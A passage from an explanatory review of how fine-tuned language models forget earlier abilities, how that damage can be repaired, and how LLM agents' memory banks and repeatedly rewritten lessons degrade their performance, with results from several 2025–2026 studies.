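where ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. For a gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁸, typical of the output embeddings, the step is two-thirds of the full learning rate. With ε at 10⁻⁴, it is one five-thousandth.

Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. This removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, with up to 12 billion weights, and generally did not reduce learning. The exception was a 410-million-weight model, where two of six runs recovered little and also learned less Korean. An eighth configuration, with 160 million weights, collapsed at its usual learning rate. In one model, adding a little replay increased the reduction in forgetting to 79.8%.

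Because moving these embeddings causes so much forgetting, Han and colleagues tested whether moving them back afterwards would repair it. They subtracted the movement that the embeddings had in common, in full or in part, but this reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. They attribute this to other changes that compensate for the embeddings' drift as it happens and protect some of the old ability. A later edit to the embeddings upsets that compensation.

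The two-weight network has the same problem. It started with weights of 1 and 1 and could learn a new item without losing the old one by moving to 3 and −1, because the old answer is the sum of the weights, which is 2 in both cases. Restoring only the first weight to its original value of 1 changes the old answer to 0.

The place where forgetting starts may therefore be the wrong place to repair it. These edits to the output embeddings could not bring back the model's English, but that does not prove the English is gone. The result means developers need to have this protection in place before training starts.

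Where forgetting happens also depends on the new data. When Han and colleagues trained models on English instructions, which use familiar tokens, most of the forgetting moved into the body. The same weights there serve old and new abilities, and slowing their updates reduced learning in one of two models. Differences in training data may be why studies disagree about the location. Freezing the lowest layers, which helped in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, increased forgetting and impaired learning in a model trained on Korean.

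Developers can estimate the risk of forgetting by counting tokens. Han and colleagues measured the share of old text made up of tokens that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, this share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order. The count can rank datasets by how much forgetting they cause in one model, but it does not predict how much a given model will forget.

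### Repairing a finished model

Two methods from 2026 reportedly have more success with models that have already forgotten. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) split the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into patterns, discard the weak ones and add the strong ones back to the original weights. For a square matrix, a pattern counts as strong if its singular value is more than about 2.86 times the median. If the values are 12, 5, 1, 0.9 and 0.7, the median is 1, so only the first two patterns stay. They regard the weak patterns as noise that builds up during training and that the training objective does not remove.

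They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell and 55 rose by at least 3 points. The repair recovered an average of 80.9% of the losses while keeping 73.1% of the incidental gains and 97.3% of the accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks. In the worst case, training on medical questions cut Qwen's score on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 87.6% of that loss, which would put the score at about 82%.

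A simple blend of the original and fine-tuned weights undid 76.3% of the damage, almost as much as the spectral method, but kept only 55.8% of the incidental gains. The spectral method's main advantage is therefore that it keeps more of those gains.

Abro and Tahir restored old abilities by discarding the weak patterns in the weight change and keeping the strong ones, while Palit and colleagues did so by removing the strongest. The two results may be compatible, because the strongest pattern carries the common shift mainly early in training, while changes specific to single facts are probably spread over many weaker patterns. But neither result proves that the old abilities survived in the fine-tuned weights. Removing any part of the change moves the weights partway back to their original values, and the recovered abilities could come from those values.

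*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that corrects the model's final internal activity before the model scores the tokens. A gate takes the prompt as input and is trained to apply the correction to general questions but not to questions from the fine-tuned domain.

They first train such side networks for several fine-tuned models, using general questions with correct answers. They then train another network to generate a suitable side network for a new model, without training that model further. The generating network takes as input the differences between the new model's internal activity and the original model's on 150 general prompts.

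Tang and colleagues report that the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general tests and kept 99.5% of their score in the fine-tuned domain. The first figure sounds better than it is, because the damaged models already stood at about 82% before the repair. These are the averages over three fine-tuned versions of each model:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
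|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

The repair recovered about three-quarters of the loss in Qwen and half of it in Llama. Some of this must be new learning in the side network, since one repaired Qwen model averaged 66.7, above the original's 63.3. But another Qwen model had dropped from 39.3% to zero on a mathematics test, and the repair brought it back to 35.8%. A side network with fewer than 10 million weights is unlikely to contain that much mathematics, so most of the ability had probably survived in the frozen model.

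### How much released models forget

Experiments on forgetting often use narrow data that makes the problem easy to see. But in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models, mostly ones released by developers, before and after a stage of training. They tracked each question separately on 12 benchmarks. If a model starts failing 10% of the questions and starts passing another 10%, its average stays the same and hides the loss. For multiple-choice tests, they also subtracted an estimate of the changes due to lucky guesses.

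Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, less than many earlier studies had suggested. Models forgot the most on questions about culture and general knowledge, and they often improved at mathematics and logic. Larger models usually forgot less than smaller ones from the same family. After extensive reasoning training, models trained on a broad mixture of data did better than those trained only on code, but no single factor explained all the results.

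Some of the apparent forgetting was a formatting problem. Models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, or gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. Harmon and colleagues caution that their measure may count such failures as forgetting even though the model still has the knowledge. Similarly, the gains may come from following instructions better, which can let a model show more of what it already knew, rather than from new knowledge.

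Harmon and colleagues also blended each trained model with its earlier version. For two of the three models, even a small share of the earlier weights made performance worse, whereas a similar blend had repaired much of the damage in Abro and Tahir's models. Harmon and colleagues suspect their own models had moved further from the original weights than Abro and Tahir's had.

In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues separate a model's underlying abilities from its default behaviour and its compliance with required formats. They tested models with up to 80 billion weights and found pronounced changes in default behaviour and robustness as well as losses of knowledge. Fine-tuning on instructions caused the largest changes. Later training on people's preferences between answers partly restored lost abilities, which suggests that some had been out of reach rather than erased.

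The evidence that old learning survives is strongest for habits, formats and general skills, which a new prompt or a few examples can bring back. Separate facts also survive short training, but they fade one by one, and a model with no spare capacity may lose some. Harmon and colleagues found more forgetting in culture and general knowledge than in other areas, which fits this pattern, though their tests cannot distinguish an erased fact from one that is out of reach. Their proposed remedies include retrieval, which lets a model look facts up in an external store instead of relying as much on its weights.

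## Agents that store every experience

Many agents keep records of their own past work in a memory bank, outside the model's weights. Such an agent handles each task in the same way:

1. A task arrives, such as a question about a hospital's patient records.
2. Software compares the task with those in the memory bank and picks the K most similar episodes. K is usually small, between one and six in the experiments below.
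3. The software puts these episodes into the prompt as worked examples, followed by the new task.
4. The model writes an answer or a plan.
5. The agent stores the new episode or discards it. Under the add-all policy, it stores every one.

Step 5 is unusual for a system that retrieves text. Ordinary retrieval systems only read from their stores, whereas these agents write their own imperfect output back into theirs, as Ida (2026) points out in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides on agent memory.

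### Limits on what the agent can retrieve

Text takes up little storage, so a memory bank can keep growing long after a network of fixed size would be full. But the agent reads only K records at a time, whether the bank holds 100 or 100,000. A larger K makes every prompt longer and more expensive, and models have a maximum prompt length. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that works around this by storing its experience as computer code, reading an index of that code, and opening an entry only when it needs the details.

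A common search method turns each text into an embedding, a list of d numbers, and returns the records whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the task's embedding. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that d limits which combinations of records such a search can return.

They treat every query and record as a vector of length 1, and require each record in the right set to outscore every record outside it by at least 2γ. Two queries with different right sets must then be at least 2γ apart, because each has to favour some record that the other has to rank lower. If we draw a ball of radius γ around each query, no two balls overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows as the dth power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit. If every set of k records is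 the right answer to some query, then

number of possible sets of k records ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

A bank of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs. With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the right-hand side is 11^d, so the embedding needs at least six dimensions to return any pair. It needs at least 3,296 dimensions to return any set of 1,000 records from a bank of a million. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

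These figures are minimums, and real requirements are higher. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit every pair, without needing them to represent any language, and still needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 records, compared with the theorem's minimum of four.

They then tested real embedding models on 50,000 short texts, each listing things that one person likes. The questions had the form "who likes X?", and each had two right answers. The best models struggled to find even 20% of the right people in their top 100 results. Embeddings with 12 dimensions are enough in principle for a version with only 46 texts, but no model solved it even with 20 results per question. Training one of the models on similar examples barely helped.

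Keyword search was almost perfect on the 46 original texts, but its score fell by almost 90% when synonyms replaced the words in them. The questions themselves were easy, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, answered all 1,000 correctly when it read all 46 texts at once. A system with enough computing power can therefore do better by using embeddings to find a long list of candidates and a language model to choose among them.

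The theorem is not the main obstacle for most agents today. A bank of 1,000 records with K = 4 needs at least 11 dimensions, and ordinary embeddings have many more. An agent also rarely needs one exact set of records, since any of several similar episodes may help. The limit matters more when a task combines experiences that have little in common. The agent may then fail even though the bank contains every record it needs.

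### Storing everything against storing selectively

Xiong and colleagues tested what happens when the memory bank fills with an agent's own work. They used three existing agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The first answers questions about electronic health records by writing code, and retrieves four past episodes for each question. The second plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and retrieves one episode. The third identifies the type of attack in network traffic from 34 options, and retrieves three episodes.

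Each agent started with a small bank of correct episodes (100 of them for the medical agent) and worked through a long series of tasks under one of four policies:

- **Fixed:** the agent never adds anything.
- **Add-all:** it adds every episode.
- **Coarse selection:** it adds an episode if a language model judges that the agent succeeded.
- **Strict selection:** it adds an episode only if the result agrees with the true answer. This stands in for a careful human checker.

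For driving, "agrees" means that the planned path is on average less than 2.5 metres from the one in the reference data.

Xiong and colleagues released the study in 2025 and a revised version in July 2026. The revised version uses three judges for coarse selection, and the success rates below are from that version, as Ida reproduces them.

| Policy | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
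|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.8% | 40.1% | 71.5% |
| Add-all | 13.1% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Coarse, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 36.9% | 74.0% |
| Coarse, judged by GPT-4.1-mini | 32.2% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| Coarse, judged by fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini | 34.7% | 47.4% | 79.5% |
| Strict | 38.5% | 51.0% | 85.4% |

Add-all did worse than adding nothing in all three cases. The revised version also includes an artificial task, predicting the output of a hidden linear function, and the order was the same (55.5% for add-all, 67.5% for fixed and 71.0% for strict). The 2025 version reported almost the same figures for medical records and driving. For intrusion detection, however, add-all (60.0%) and fixed memory (60.3%) were about equal, and strict selection reached only 63.3%. The harm from add-all is therefore well supported for the medical records and driving agents and somewhat less certain for the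 intrusion detection agent.

Strict selection also makes the bank much larger, yet it more than doubled the medical agent's success rate, so adding records is not harmful in itself. A bigger bank is more likely to contain a close match for the next task. For the medical agent, this benefit was large enough that adding records chosen by a poor judge still worked better than keeping the memory fixed, but for driving, the two judges without fine-tuning gave no improvement.

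Strict selection uses the true answers, which Xiong and colleagues also used to score the agents and which working agents usually lack. People ask an agent about a patient's records because they don't already have the answer, so a person would have to check its work afterwards. The strict results therefore show how much good selection helps, but not that an agent can select well by itself. The fine-tuned judge is a more realistic test. It learned from 300 labelled episodes and achieved most of the gain on medical records, although Ida doubts that 300 labels for every kind of task are cheap, particularly where the right answer is hard to define.

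Stronger models might also be better at ignoring bad examples. In the 2025 version, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They found the same trends for fixed memory and strict selection, but did not test add-all with these models.

### How one mistake leads to others

Add-all does harm mainly because agents imitate what they retrieve, which Xiong and colleagues named "experience-following". For the medical agent, they measured how similar each new question was to the closest retrieved one, then used a plagiarism detector to compare the code the agent wrote for the two. The code tended to be more similar when the questions were.

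The records are supposed to help in this way, since step 3 presents them as examples to follow. A close match tends to produce a good result when the records are good, but agents with a bank full of mistakes did badly even when they found very close matches. The link between similar tasks and similar results was weaker with fixed memory, probably because a small bank seldom has a close match and the model must work out more itself.

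Agents don't imitate every record, however. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of four kinds of agent and found that the agents' decisions did not always depend on it.

When an agent imitates its records, errors can accumulate. Suppose it copies 80% of the error in the record it retrieves and adds a new error of 1. Starting from a perfect record, its first result has an error of 1. If it stores each result and retrieves it for the next task, the error rises to 1.8, then 2.44, and continues towards 5. If the agent stores only results with an error below 2, it keeps the first two, and no later result has an error above 2.44.

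Xiong and colleagues tested for this "error propagation" in the driving agent. For each policy, they also ran a variant that retrieved the same episodes but replaced the path the agent had planned with the correct one. In the example above, this would keep the error at 1.

The variants with correct paths did better from the start. Under add-all and coarse selection, the gap then widened as the agent completed more tasks, as we would expect if errors build up from one record to the next. Under strict selection, the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the correct paths.

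Ida offers a plausible explanation for that odd last result. The "correct" path is the one a human driver took, which may not be the best example for the agent to follow. On the hidden linear function, where the right answer is exact, the agent's own records never overtook the correct ones.

### Correct episodes that mislead

Checking each episode before storing it misses some bad records. Suppose the medical agent must count the different drugs a patient takes, and its code counts the rows in the prescription table. If no drug appears twice, the answer is right and even a strict judge accepts the episode. The same code gives the wrong answer for the next patient, who has two prescriptions for the same drug.

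Xiong and colleagues call this problem "misaligned experience replay." A stored record looks correct and resembles the new task, but is of little use for it or even misleads the agent. They found such records by checking which ones a deletion rule later removed for poor results. The removed records were about as similar to the new tasks as the ones that stayed, but the agent's output resembled them much less. Neither a record's own answer nor its similarity to the task reveals the problem, so it can be detected only after the agent has used the record.

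### Rules for deleting records

Xiong and colleagues compared three ways to remove records from the bank. Periodic deletion removes those that the agent hardly uses. At regular intervals, it deletes a record if

number of retrievals since the last check ≤ α

For the medical agent, α was 0 and the interval between checks was 200 tasks. Each task retrieves four records, which makes 800 retrievals between checks, so at most 800 records can remain after a check.

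History-based deletion removes records that lead to poor results. After each task, a judge scores the outcome, and the score counts towards every record that the agent retrieved for it. The rule deletes a record if it has had at least n retrievals and

(sum of its scores) / (number of its retrievals) ≤ β

For the medical agent with the strict judge, n was 5 and β was 0.7. A record used in ten tasks, six of them successful, has an average of 0.6 and is deleted. A record used in only four tasks, all of them failures, is kept for now because four results are too few to judge it.

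The third method combines the two rules. Ida describes it as deleting any record that fails either test, and this must be how it worked, because it left fewer records than either rule alone. The formula in the 2025 version instead multiplies the two rules together, which would delete a record only if it failed both tests.

The table gives the 2025 results for strict selection, with the size of the bank at the end.

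| Deletion rule | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012 records) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Periodic | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| History-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

The medical agent did best with a quarter of its records. Periodic deletion made little difference to success rates, so most of what it removed was redundant. In the revised version, history-based deletion again helped all three agents, but every deletion rule made predictions of the hidden linear function worse. Combined deletion, for example, lowered the success rate on that task from 71.0% to 66.6%. Nearly every accurate record may be useful there, because each gives the model another point for estimating the function.

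How well deletion works depends heavily on the judge. With coarse selection in the 2025 version, deletion lowered the success rate in eight of nine comparisons. The worst case was history-based deletion in intrusion detection, where the rate fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The same judge controls what enters the bank and what leaves it, so if it scores a certain kind of error as a success, it will approve the bad record and then the later results that copy it. Repeated use corrects for random error in a record's scores, but not for a mistake the judge makes every time.

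A small bank can also work if the judge is good. Xiong and colleagues limited the medical agent to 100 records, the same size as its fixed memory. After each task, they applied periodic deletion and, if the bank was still too large, removed the record with the lowest average score. The agent did much better than it had with the fixed 100 records. When a store is full, success in later tasks is a good basis for choosing what to remove. A replay buffer that keeps an even sample of the past does not use this information.

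These scores can guide retrieval as well as deletion. *MemRL* (2026) keeps the model's weights frozen and attaches a learned measure of usefulness to each record, which helps decide which records the agent retrieves. It reports a strong correlation between this measure and success. The agent can then leave a bad record out of the prompt while keeping it in the bank, which makes a mistaken judgement easier to reverse.

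### Accurate memories that make answers worse

The harm described so far comes from records that are wrong or that the agent applies badly to a closely related task. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can do worse even when its memory is accurate and relevant. Each of its 1,050 cases consists of an earlier conversation of 18 to 40 turns and a final question that a model can answer without that conversation.

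In one case, the user asked Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to reach 24 using the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1. The solution needs a factorial: 4! × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24. The model found it without memory. When its memory contained correct solutions to earlier puzzles that needed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, it kept trying those four operations and missed the answer.

In another example, a child has a severe allergic reaction and the model recommends epinephrine, the standard treatment. The user replies with abuse, because this child has a rare condition that makes the drug dangerous. The final question is about a different, healthy child who has been stung by a bee. With the earlier exchange in its history, the model would not recommend epinephrine.

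Wang and colleagues compared five ways of supplying the earlier conversation, which were including all of it and using each of four existing memory systems. Language models graded the answers for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. Without memory, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview averaged 85.2% and Qwen3-30B, an open model, averaged 81.8%. With memory, Gemini scored between 54.7% and 71.2%, and Qwen between 62.9% and 71.0%.

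In one of the four categories, the conversations contain deliberately false claims, such as a favourable definition of "teratogenic" (harmful to a developing fetus). In the other three, where the memories are accurate, the best method with memory averages 71.7% for Gemini, compared with 81.6% without memory, and 72.7% for Qwen, compared with 78.7%. Accurate memories therefore also lowered scores, though by less than in the headline figures.

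The length of the conversation does not explain the loss. When Wang and colleagues removed the abuse from the medical cases but kept the facts about the patient, Gemini's score rose from 69.4% to 84.3%, close to the 86.7% it scored without memory. In a set of cases where a rule from one task does not apply to the next, Gemini scored 92.3% without memory, 94.4% with a harmless history and 31.1% with a misleading one. A quarter of the misleading history lowered the score to 36.0%.

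*The Compliance Trap* (2026), which introduces a different benchmark also called MemTrapBench, reached a similar conclusion with agents that use websites. Each task came with a helpful memory, a conflicting one and one from an unrelated task, all of similar length. The unrelated memory made almost no difference, so the content of the conflicting memory caused the harm.

Every case in Wang and colleagues' test is designed to make memory mislead the model, so the scores don't measure how often memory does harm in normal use. Some of the harm is easy to prevent. When the researchers told the model to consider whether its memories apply before using them, scores rose by 11 to 15 percentage points for Gemini and by 2.5 to 4 for Qwen, and scores on an ordinary memory test did not fall.

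### When accumulated experience helps

Results on ordinary tasks are more favourable to memory. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* compares agents that all use GPT-4.1-mini, work through a series of tasks and may learn after each one. On simulated science experiments, an agent without memory completed 20.8% of tasks, and two agents that stored experience as text completed 30.2% and 33.6%. On household tasks, the agent without memory completed 29.9%, and the other two completed 60.1% and 37.3%.

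But on a third benchmark, crafting objects from materials, the same two agents did worse than the one without memory (36.8% and 29.9%, compared with 41.0%) and took almost twice as many steps. So the same method of storing experience can help with one kind of task and hurt with another. This is not a direct test of add-all, because both agents condense their episodes into lessons or workflows.

The agent that stores its experience as code did better than the one without memory on all three benchmarks, scoring 34.8%, 41.7% and 49.6%. Before accepting an update, it runs all its stored procedures and rejects the update if any fails. This check selects updates without needing the correct answers, but code can run without errors and still describe the world wrongly.

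### How far the likeness to catastrophic interference goes

An agent that stores everything can end up performing worse than one that stopped learning at the start, even though its old records stay intact, unlike the weights in McCloskey and Cohen's network. Suppose a memory bank has four good records with a similarity of 0.80 to a certain question. The agent then answers some related questions wrongly and stores four bad records with a similarity of 0.85. If the search returns the four most similar records (K = 4), it now returns only the bad ones. Deleting them makes the good records retrievable again immediately, without retraining. Interleaving the tasks would have preserved the addition facts in McCloskey and Cohen's network, but it would not remove the bad records from the memory bank.

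Networks and memory banks are more alike in what determines the damage. By the overlap formula, a new item harms an old one in proportion to their similarity and to the error on the new item. Similarly, a bad record can affect only tasks similar enough to retrieve it, and it does more harm the more wrong it is. But the network's error is the distance between its current answer and the right one, so learning something true can do great damage, as it did with the penguin. In the memory bank, the error is usually a mistake in the record itself, and a true record does harm mainly when the agent applies it to a task it doesn't fit.

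In another test, which resembles sequential training, Xiong and colleagues sorted the medical and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and gave the agents one group after another. The agents with strict selection and deletion did almost as well as when the tasks were mixed, and the driving agent with strict selection alone did better. The test shows that the agents could adapt to new kinds of task, but it didn't measure whether they kept their skill at the old ones, because they never went back to the first group.

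They could have lost some of that skill through deletion, the only step in the cycle that destroys old learning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, describe a dilemma for agents whose surroundings change. Outdated rules mislead these agents, but if they discard the rules, they have nothing to use when the old conditions return. Periodic deletion makes the second problem likely for rare tasks. If the agent checks its records every 200 tasks, it will probably delete a record that it needs once every 500 tasks before the next use, however good the record is.

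## Agents that keep rewriting their memory

An agent that deletes an episode loses whatever it could still have learned from it, so many agents compress episodes into shorter lessons instead. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of a user who corrects an assistant's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The assistant can turn these three records into a single note that the user prefers the day before the month. Researchers call this consolidation, a term borrowed from the study of human memory.

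Compression frees space in the prompt, since the record of a task may be mostly web pages or program output that the agent will never need again. It also reduces repetition. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned the same lesson about multi-page search results in five tasks and wrote it down five times. When an agent searches such a memory, every entry added to the prompt can be a copy of the same lesson.

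### One rewriting step

Dylan Zhang, Yanshan Lin and colleagues studied what happens when a language model keeps updating such lessons, in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Much of their evidence comes from puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another, and the agent has to write a program that applies the rule. In one version, the agent keeps a buffer of recent solutions and a separate list of lessons, which it updates as follows:

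1. The agent solves a puzzle and adds its program to the buffer.
2. The model reads the buffer and the lessons. It can leave both as they are, delete some solutions, or turn some solutions into lessons.
3. If it chooses to write lessons, it produces a complete replacement for the list. It can keep an old lesson by giving its number, merge several, or write new ones.
4. The software removes the solutions that the model used, along with every old lesson that the new list does not mention.

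In one example, the list held a single lesson about joining two grids side by side. The model picked two solved puzzles in which only the objects inside a rectangular frame remain, and wrote two detailed lessons about frames. It left out the old lesson, so the agent lost it, even though nothing in the frame puzzles contradicted it.

### Lessons that help at first and then do harm

Zhang and colleagues found that lessons often improved an agent's performance early on and then stopped helping. They tested Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns episodes into step-by-step procedures, on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The success rate was 0.64 with a memory made from 8 examples but 0.20 with one made from 128, the same as with no memory. This decline did not occur when the agent kept the episodes themselves. On simulated science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then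 fell, sometimes below the level without memory.

Bad experience could explain such a decline, so the researchers tested the effect of rewriting on correct solutions. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had solved without memory. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle, using the correct solution. After ten passes through the set, it solved only 10 of the 19, or about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but according to the results, this is roughly the success rate.) When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions together, it solved 18.

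After 190 updates, the memory consisted of one lesson, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was left. A new puzzle instead required removing every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 passed all ten tests of its program without memory, but with the lesson it mistook the coloured object for a frame, produced an empty grid and failed all ten.

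The fall from 100% to 53% probably overstates the damage, because GPT-5.4 does not solve the same puzzles every time. In ten repeats of the experiment, accuracy averaged 70.0% with lessons written from all the solutions together and 55.8% with lessons updated one puzzle at a time. The researchers also ran a larger test on 33 puzzles that the model solved at least half the time without memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
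|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one pass | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 |

A model that solves a puzzle half the time has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of failing it ten times in a row, so bad luck can't explain 11 unsolved puzzles. Although the lessons made those puzzles impossible for the model, the average hardly changed after one pass because they also raised its accuracy on the other 22 to about 83%, from at most 63% without memory. After ten passes, accuracy on the puzzles it could still solve had fallen to about 64%.

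More capable models did not avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their memory, so that each could inspect, revise and delete whatever it wanted. They tested each model on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

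The best score is the highest of several measurements, so chance inflates it slightly and some decline from it is expected. Comparing the final score with the score without memory avoids this problem. Two models ended 10 points below their scores without memory, one ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points above. All seven published memory systems the researchers tried also fell from their peak in at least one test, but some decline would be expected there too.

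Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so long prompts were not the main cause. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the winning prompt included an instruction to treat the lessons in memory as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

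### What causes the damage

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the update was harmful by giving 400 solved puzzles to GPT-5.4, one at a time, and restricting what it could do with its lessons. They then tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of them.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
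| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw episodes | 76.6% |

The researchers call rewriting in place the most damaging step, but these figures only modestly support that claim. Preventing it raised accuracy by 6.8 points, no more than the typical variation between repeated runs. Hiding the earlier lessons raised accuracy by another 20 points. A model that can see a mistaken lesson may misread the next puzzle in the same way, much as errors spread when an agent copies its own bad episodes.

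Hiding earlier lessons from the model is impractical because it can't check new lessons against old ones to avoid repetition. In tests with eight puzzles per update, the model accumulated almost five times as many lessons and eventually exceeded the prompt limit. Hiding the lessons did not improve accuracy in those tests either. Deleting lessons without editing them worked well with both one and eight puzzles per update.

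The raw episodes in the table contained correct program code. When the researchers stored the same experience in ordinary language, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with lessons that the model wrote once and never saw again. Writing a lesson therefore seems to lose little, at least compared with describing the experience in words. The puzzles also suit raw episodes unusually well. They have 42 combinations of six ways to select objects and seven ways to change them. If the 400 examples cover these evenly, the agent has nine or ten programs for each combination and can often copy one that does what it needs.

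Small losses at each update can add up to a large one. Suppose each update preserves 99% of the useful detail in memory and nothing restores the rest. After 400 updates, one per puzzle, less than 2% is left. If the agent updates only once every 32 puzzles, it makes 13 updates and keeps about 88%. In the experiment, accuracy was 59.0% when the agent updated after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when it updated after each one.

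Real losses can be much more sudden. In a test on simulated household tasks, one update merged 50 lessons into a single ten-step procedure, reducing the memory from about 48,500 characters to 2,000. Three agents that used this memory then completed 6, 10 and 13 fewer of the 48 test tasks.

### How a lesson goes wrong

Before a model can generalise from several episodes, it has to identify which ones belong together. When Zhang and colleagues made GPT-5.4 write lessons after every update, it often combined different types of puzzle in one lesson. One lesson began with the rule for keeping objects inside a frame, then added instructions to look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and mark the centre of the inner object with its colour. No type of puzzle in the test required this combination. The model could sort the types correctly given time, but its store of episodes didn't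 cover all six types until it had seen 568 examples.

Repeated rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons from 768 episodes, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then updated them 200 times. After 20 updates, the memory still had separate advice for heating, cooling and cleaning. By the end, 21 of its 38 lessons included an instruction to always light objects with the desk lamp while planning and fetching, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks required the lamp. The largest agent completed 41 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 without memory.

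If the recent episodes are too similar, the model may mistake their incidental details for a general rule. One lesson was to put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, because the mug had gone there in the episode. In other tasks of the same type, the heated object belongs on a countertop or shelf. Similarly, when every example in the puzzle experiments came from one type, the agent could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

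A frequently used lesson can still be wrong. In a study by Jayaram and colleagues, an agent learned from many episodes to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and missed the rest. The researchers had to correct the lesson by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until it received an empty page.

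A lesson's vote count can also mislead. In one run of ExpeL, a system that scores its lessons, the top lesson had 99 votes, but the system had carried the votes over each time it replaced the lesson's text. The lesson began as specific advice about examining an object with a tool and ended as a recommendation to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal".

### How far this resembles catastrophic forgetting

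Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting. Their agents lost the ability to solve a fixed set of puzzles even though no new tasks had been introduced. Mixing task types in one update made the agents' lessons worse, although mixing protects neural networks against forgetting. The model produced better lessons when it processed the same episodes together rather than one by one. The damaged memories also contained false rules, whereas forgetting is usually described as old knowledge fading.

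The result for mixed updates does point to a difference in mechanism. Interleaved training corrects damage to a network's old answers as it arises, but a model that rewrites lessons has no such correction unless someone tests the new wording on the old tasks. This may also explain why the agent did worse after ten passes through the puzzles than after one, even though cycling through the same tasks limits forgetting in linear models.

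The other arguments distinguish the two problems less clearly. The order of training matters in networks too, as it did with the addition facts. Networks also produce false generalisations, as when one network gave the penguin answers for all animals.

New tasks can also damage an agent's old lessons, much as they damage old learning in a network. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 15 types of science task in sequence. One version kept adding to a shared set of lessons, while the other wrote a new set for each task. The version with the shared set scored 203 points lower in total. According to a language model that judged the lessons, the shared set contained about five times as many overly general lessons and 20 times as many useless ones as the separate sets. On the household tasks, repeatedly updating the lessons from simple pick-and-place episodes made the agent worse at similar tasks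 in which it had to clean the object first.

A person can at least read the lessons and remove a bad one. In WebShop, one procedure had the agent keep turning pages until it found a suitable product, without any way to decide what was suitable. Removing that procedure raised one agent's successes from 7 to 14 out of 50 and another's from 18 to 23. But deletion can't bring back a good lesson that the model has overwritten. To recover it, the agent needs an older copy of the lessons or the original episodes.

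### When compression helps

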